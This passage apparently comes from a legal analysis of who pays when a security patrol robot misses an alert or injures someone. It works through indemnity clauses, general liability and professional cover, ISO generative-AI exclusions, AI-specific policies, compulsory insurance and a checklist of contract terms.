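In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at an alarm monitoring company disregarded fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the liability limits in the company's contract would not protect it if a jury found gross negligence. The same question of gross negligence would arise if a remote operator dismissed a whole night's robot alerts without looking at them.

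Allied Universal's clients also waive subrogation, an insurer's right to recover what it paid on a claim from whoever caused the loss. If the owner's insurer paid the bystander, it could not recover the money from the guard company. The owner should check that its policy allows this waiver.

### General liability insurance

A business usually turns first to its commercial general liability policy. Under the standard American form, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage caused by an "occurrence", which essentially means an accident. Coverage B pays for a list of other wrongs, including false imprisonment, malicious prosecution and defamation. In the garage case, the victim's and bystander's claims would come under Coverage A and the detained man's under Coverage B.

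The insurer also has to defend the policyholder in court if any of the allegations might be covered. In most states it must pay to defend the whole lawsuit, and that defense can cost more than the damages in a case like the detained man's.

The greatest threat to the victim's claim is an assault exclusion unrelated to AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the text of CG 40 51, an optional form from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most American insurers build on. The form excludes injury arising out of an assault "committed by anyone" or out of any act or omission by the policyholder in connection with preventing one. A claim over a late "person down" alert after an assault fits both parts.

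A guard company whose policy includes this form has no general liability cover for one of the main things clients hire it to do. The form also applies to Coverage B, so the insurer might argue that the detention arose out of the assault and is excluded too. That link may be too remote, but if the guard grabbed the man, the insurer could call that a battery.

The other exclusions depend on the robot and where it works.

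| Exclusion | How it could affect a robot |
|---|---|
| Professional services | Insurers often add it for guard and technology companies, and may argue that monitoring alerts is a professional service |
| Vehicles | A garage robot is probably not an "auto", because its maker did not design it for public roads |
| Aircraft | A security drone that the policyholder owns or operates normally has no cover |
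| Privacy statutes | A claim over an unlawful face scan may fall outside Coverage B |

The standard form also treats a land vehicle as an "auto" if a motor vehicle insurance law applies to it. If a legislature used such a law to require insurance for patrol robots, it could accidentally bring them under the vehicle exclusion and remove them from the policies that cover them now.

Courts disagree about the privacy exclusion. *Citizens Insurance v. Wynndalco* (2023) involved an Illinois company sued for allegedly helping to supply Clearview AI's face search to Chicago police. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, found the exclusion ambiguous and required the insurer to defend the company. An Illinois appeals court rejected that reasoning later that year.

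An owner that agrees to indemnify a guard company faces another gap in its insurance. Coverage A normally pays for bodily injury liability that the policyholder has taken on from someone else in a business contract, but Coverage B generally doesn't cover liability taken on this way. An owner that signed Allied Universal's terms might therefore be insured for the bystander's wrist injury but not for the guard's false imprisonment of a visitor.

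### Professional, product and cyber policies

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for mistakes in providing a service, such as ignoring an alert or sending guards to the wrong floor. It can cover claims that the general policy leaves out under a professional services exclusion. But many professional policies exclude bodily injury, so a guard company with both exclusions has no cover when a missed alert leaves someone badly hurt. Some specialist insurers sell guard companies both kinds of cover together, which makes such a gap less likely.

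Professional policies usually pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, whereas most general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the claim comes later. If the detained man sues after 14 months and the guard company has changed insurers, the professional policy it held on the night of the incident probably won't pay. The company should report all three incidents to its insurers within days, before anyone sues.

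The maker needs product liability cover for injuries that a defective robot causes. Its technology errors and omissions policy mainly covers customers' financial losses when the software fails, and it often excludes bodily injury.

Cyber insurance covers data breaches and some privacy claims but commonly excludes bodily injury. If a hacker steered a robot into a pedestrian, the cyber insurer could refuse to pay for the injury, and the general liability insurer might refuse too if its policy has a cyber exclusion. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that claims over biometric technology may fall under cyber, technology or general liability policies, so a company facing such a claim should notify the insurer on each policy.

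A client can ask to become an additional insured on the supplier's policy. Cobalt offers this on written request. The client can then claim directly from the insurer, even if the supplier is insolvent. But the client gets only the cover the policy provides, so an assault exclusion would affect both companies.

### AI exclusions

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for losses involving it by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers now fear one error could produce thousands of claims at once, as when a miscalibrated vision system passes an entire run of defective products. A robot maker would create the same problem by sending a faulty detection update to every robot it rents out.

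In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 applies to Coverages A and B, CG 40 48 only to Coverage B, and CG 35 08 to product liability. All three define generative AI broadly, as software that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", including text, pictures, sound, video and computer code.

This definition may or may not cover a detector that labels a man on the floor "person down" with a score of 0.62. The insurer would argue that the label is a text response from a trained model. The guard company would reply that the detector classifies an image without creating anything, and that the insurer's reading would leave the word "generative" with no effect. Courts generally interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer.

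The drafting history may also help the guard company. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, ISO's parent company, Verisk, drew on definitions from governments and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC describes generative AI as producing content similar to existing data or content, and a confidence score doesn't seem to fit that description. The guard company therefore probably has the better argument when a claim involves a simple detector.

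Its argument is much weaker if the robot uses a language model. Boston Dynamics discloses in its lease that its optional AI Visual Inspections software uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture in words. Such a model clearly fits ISO's definition. Software that writes incident summaries or composes spoken warnings may fit it too. A routine update could therefore bring a robot within the exclusion midway through a policy year without the client knowing.

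A generative AI exclusion can apply even if the model wasn't the main cause of the injury. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, points out that courts read "arising out of" broadly and require only some causal connection. If a language model summarized the garage alert and the guard misunderstood the summary, the insurer could rely on the exclusion even though the detector worked properly.

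W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion. Its definition covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output, and Reuters (2025) observed that even a statistical model might qualify. A "person down" detector would almost certainly qualify. But according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Berkley wrote it for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies. It would therefore threaten the guard company's professional cover rather than its general liability policy.

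London insurers are considering definitions of AI too. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) lists several, including the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's "a technology that is autonomous". An exclusion using that definition could apply to every accident involving a patrol robot, even one caused by a worn brake.

| Definition | Simple "person down" detector | Robot that uses a language model |
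|---|---|---|
| ISO, generative AI | Probably not covered by the definition | Yes |
| W. R. Berkley, artificial intelligence | Almost certainly | Yes |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, autonomous technology | Yes, if it is part of a self-steering robot | Yes |

It is unclear how common these exclusions are. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin also expects some insurers to charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them, partly because broad exclusions could drive customers away.

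### The nearest court ruling

No court appears to have published a decision on whether one of the new AI exclusions covers a particular loss. The closest ruling concerns an older requirement that the injury result from an accident. A Delaware court decided that Meta's insurers did not have to pay to defend the company against lawsuits over harm to young users of its platforms (Recamara, 2026, *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*). The court reasoned that harm from software working as its designers intended was not an accident.

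An insurer could make the same argument about the garage robot, since somebody deliberately set the threshold at 0.70 and the software followed it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg objects that it sees no clear reason to treat the deliberate design of software differently from that of any other product. That seems right, because engineers choose almost every feature of a product on purpose. If a deliberate design choice ruled out an accident, product liability insurance would rarely cover a design defect. The guard company can also point out that it chose a threshold to reduce false alarms and never intended anyone to lie injured for five minutes.

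### Insurance sold for AI risks

A few companies sell policies written specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy through the Lloyd's market in 2025 and has advertised limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, has advertised up to $50 million in cover for AI agents and ties that cover to an audit against its own safety standard.

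Some of these policies would not help much in the garage case. Performance cover typically pays when a system does worse than it did in an initial assessment. Suppose the detector found 28 of 40 staged falls when the insurer assessed it, and still finds as many. Missing the assault victim would then be within the expected error rate, and the insurer would owe nothing. The policy would be more likely to pay if an update had reduced the number of falls detected to 15.

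Insurers designed many AI insurance policies for chatbots and business software, so a buyer should ask whether the policy covers bodily injury and machines that move among pedestrians. It may be simpler to ask the general liability insurer to exempt the robot's detection and navigation software from its AI exclusion.

### Compulsory insurance

Several American states require insurance for delivery robots. Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania each set the minimum at $100,000 of general liability cover. Florida's minimum applies to all of an operator's robots together, so one serious accident could use it up, and the claim for the garage bystander's broken wrist alone would exceed it.

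These laws define a delivery robot as one meant to carry goods, so they don't cover security robots. Neither does the EU's Motor Insurance Directive, which applies to vehicles with a top speed above 25 kilometers an hour, or above 14 if they weigh more than 25 kilograms. The K5 weighs far more than 25 kilograms but reaches only about 5 kilometers an hour.

Since November 2023, South Korea has allowed certified outdoor robots on sidewalks and required the companies operating them to have insurance. The rule is not limited to delivery robots, so it should cover a patrol robot on a sidewalk, but probably not one that stays inside a private garage.

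American guard companies often need insurance to get a license. California requires private patrol operators to carry $1 million in coverage per occurrence for bodily injury and property damage. Florida requires security agencies to carry $300,000 of coverage, including for false arrest and detention. If a guard company runs the robot, its policy may protect the public unless an exclusion applies. A mall that rents a robot directly from the maker and has its own staff monitor it may not have to carry insurance like this.

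The main argument for compulsory insurance is that someone hit by a robot should be compensated even if a small operator can't pay. Insurers could also charge less to companies that test their robots and train their operators. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, alongside liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission did not include this in its later proposals.

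The main argument against it is that insurers have little claims data for pricing patrol robots. If the law also banned exclusions, some might refuse to insure them at all. Lam gives a similar warning about AI generally, that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". But allowing every exclusion would let an operator comply by buying a policy that paid nothing when its robot missed an assault.

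An insurance requirement limited to collisions seems justified, because pedestrians cannot choose whether a 420-pound robot shares a walkway with them, and insurers already know how to price injuries from slow-moving machines. The requirement should forbid insurers from excluding those injuries because AI was involved. Missed alerts are harder to insure, because the loss depends on what an attacker did and how quickly help would have come.

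### What the guard company pays

Suppose the guard company owes the assault victim $180,000 under a rule that makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. It also owes the bystander $120,000 and the detained man $80,000, for a total of $380,000 before legal costs.

If the company has a $1 million policy that covers all three claims, with a $25,000 deductible per occurrence, it pays $25,000 and the insurer pays $355,000. This assumes the insurer treats the whole evening as one occurrence. The insurer could easily count the late alert, the collision and the detention as three, and the company would then pay $75,000.

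If an AI exclusion removes coverage for all three claims, the guard company has to rely on the maker's indemnity. The contract may cap that indemnity at a year's rent, as Boston Dynamics' lease does. Knutsson reports that Dublin, Ohio, planned to pay $238,440 for two Knightscope robots over two years, or $59,610 per robot per year. With a cap of that amount, the guard company would pay the remaining $320,390 of the $380,000.

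| Situation | Insurer pays | Maker pays | Guard company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers everything, one deductible | $355,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Policy covers everything, three deductibles | $305,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| Assault exclusion removes only the victim's claim, one deductible | $175,000 | $0 | $205,000 |
| AI exclusion removes everything, maker pays the bystander's claim without a cap | $0 | $120,000 | $260,000 |
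| AI exclusion removes everything, maker pays up to a year's rent | $0 | $59,610 | $320,390 |
| AI exclusion removes everything, no indemnity applies | $0 | $0 | $380,000 |

The last row may be more realistic than the one above it. Boston Dynamics does not indemnify customers for losses arising from their own negligence, and the guard company owes the victim $180,000 because a jury found it negligent. Knightscope's indemnity has no cap, but it would cover the bystander's $120,000 only if Knightscope had directly caused the collision.

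The guard company could end up paying much less under a contract like Allied Universal's. If a court enforced the client's indemnity in full, the garage owner would reimburse the guard company's share of the loss. The owner would then have to find out whether its own insurer would cover that payment.

### Clauses to settle before deployment

Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's guide for builders, recommends checking a policy for CG 40 47 and bringing contracts into line with it. The same advice applies to robots. The site owner, guard company and maker should settle these points before the first patrol:

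- The indemnity covers injuries caused by the robot and its software, as well as by the maker's staff.
- Any cap on the indemnity matches the insurance limit, not a year's rent, and the section numbers are right.
- Words such as "solely" and "exclusively" don't defeat an indemnity whenever two parties share the blame.
- The contract names who sets the alert threshold, who may change it and who pays if it was careless.
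- The general liability policy has no assault or AI exclusion that reaches the robot's work, or the insurer has added a written exception.
- At least one policy pays when a missed alert leads to bodily injury.
- The client is an additional insured on the supplier's policy and has a copy of the full policy, exclusions included.
- Each insurer has agreed to any waiver of subrogation.
- The maker gives notice before an update adds a language model, so that the client can check its cover.
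- One named person notifies the maker and every insurer after an incident, within a fixed number of days.
- The company that pays for the defense cannot settle on terms that blame the other without its consent.
- The maker suspends deletion after an incident and gives both sides the video, the event log and the threshold history.
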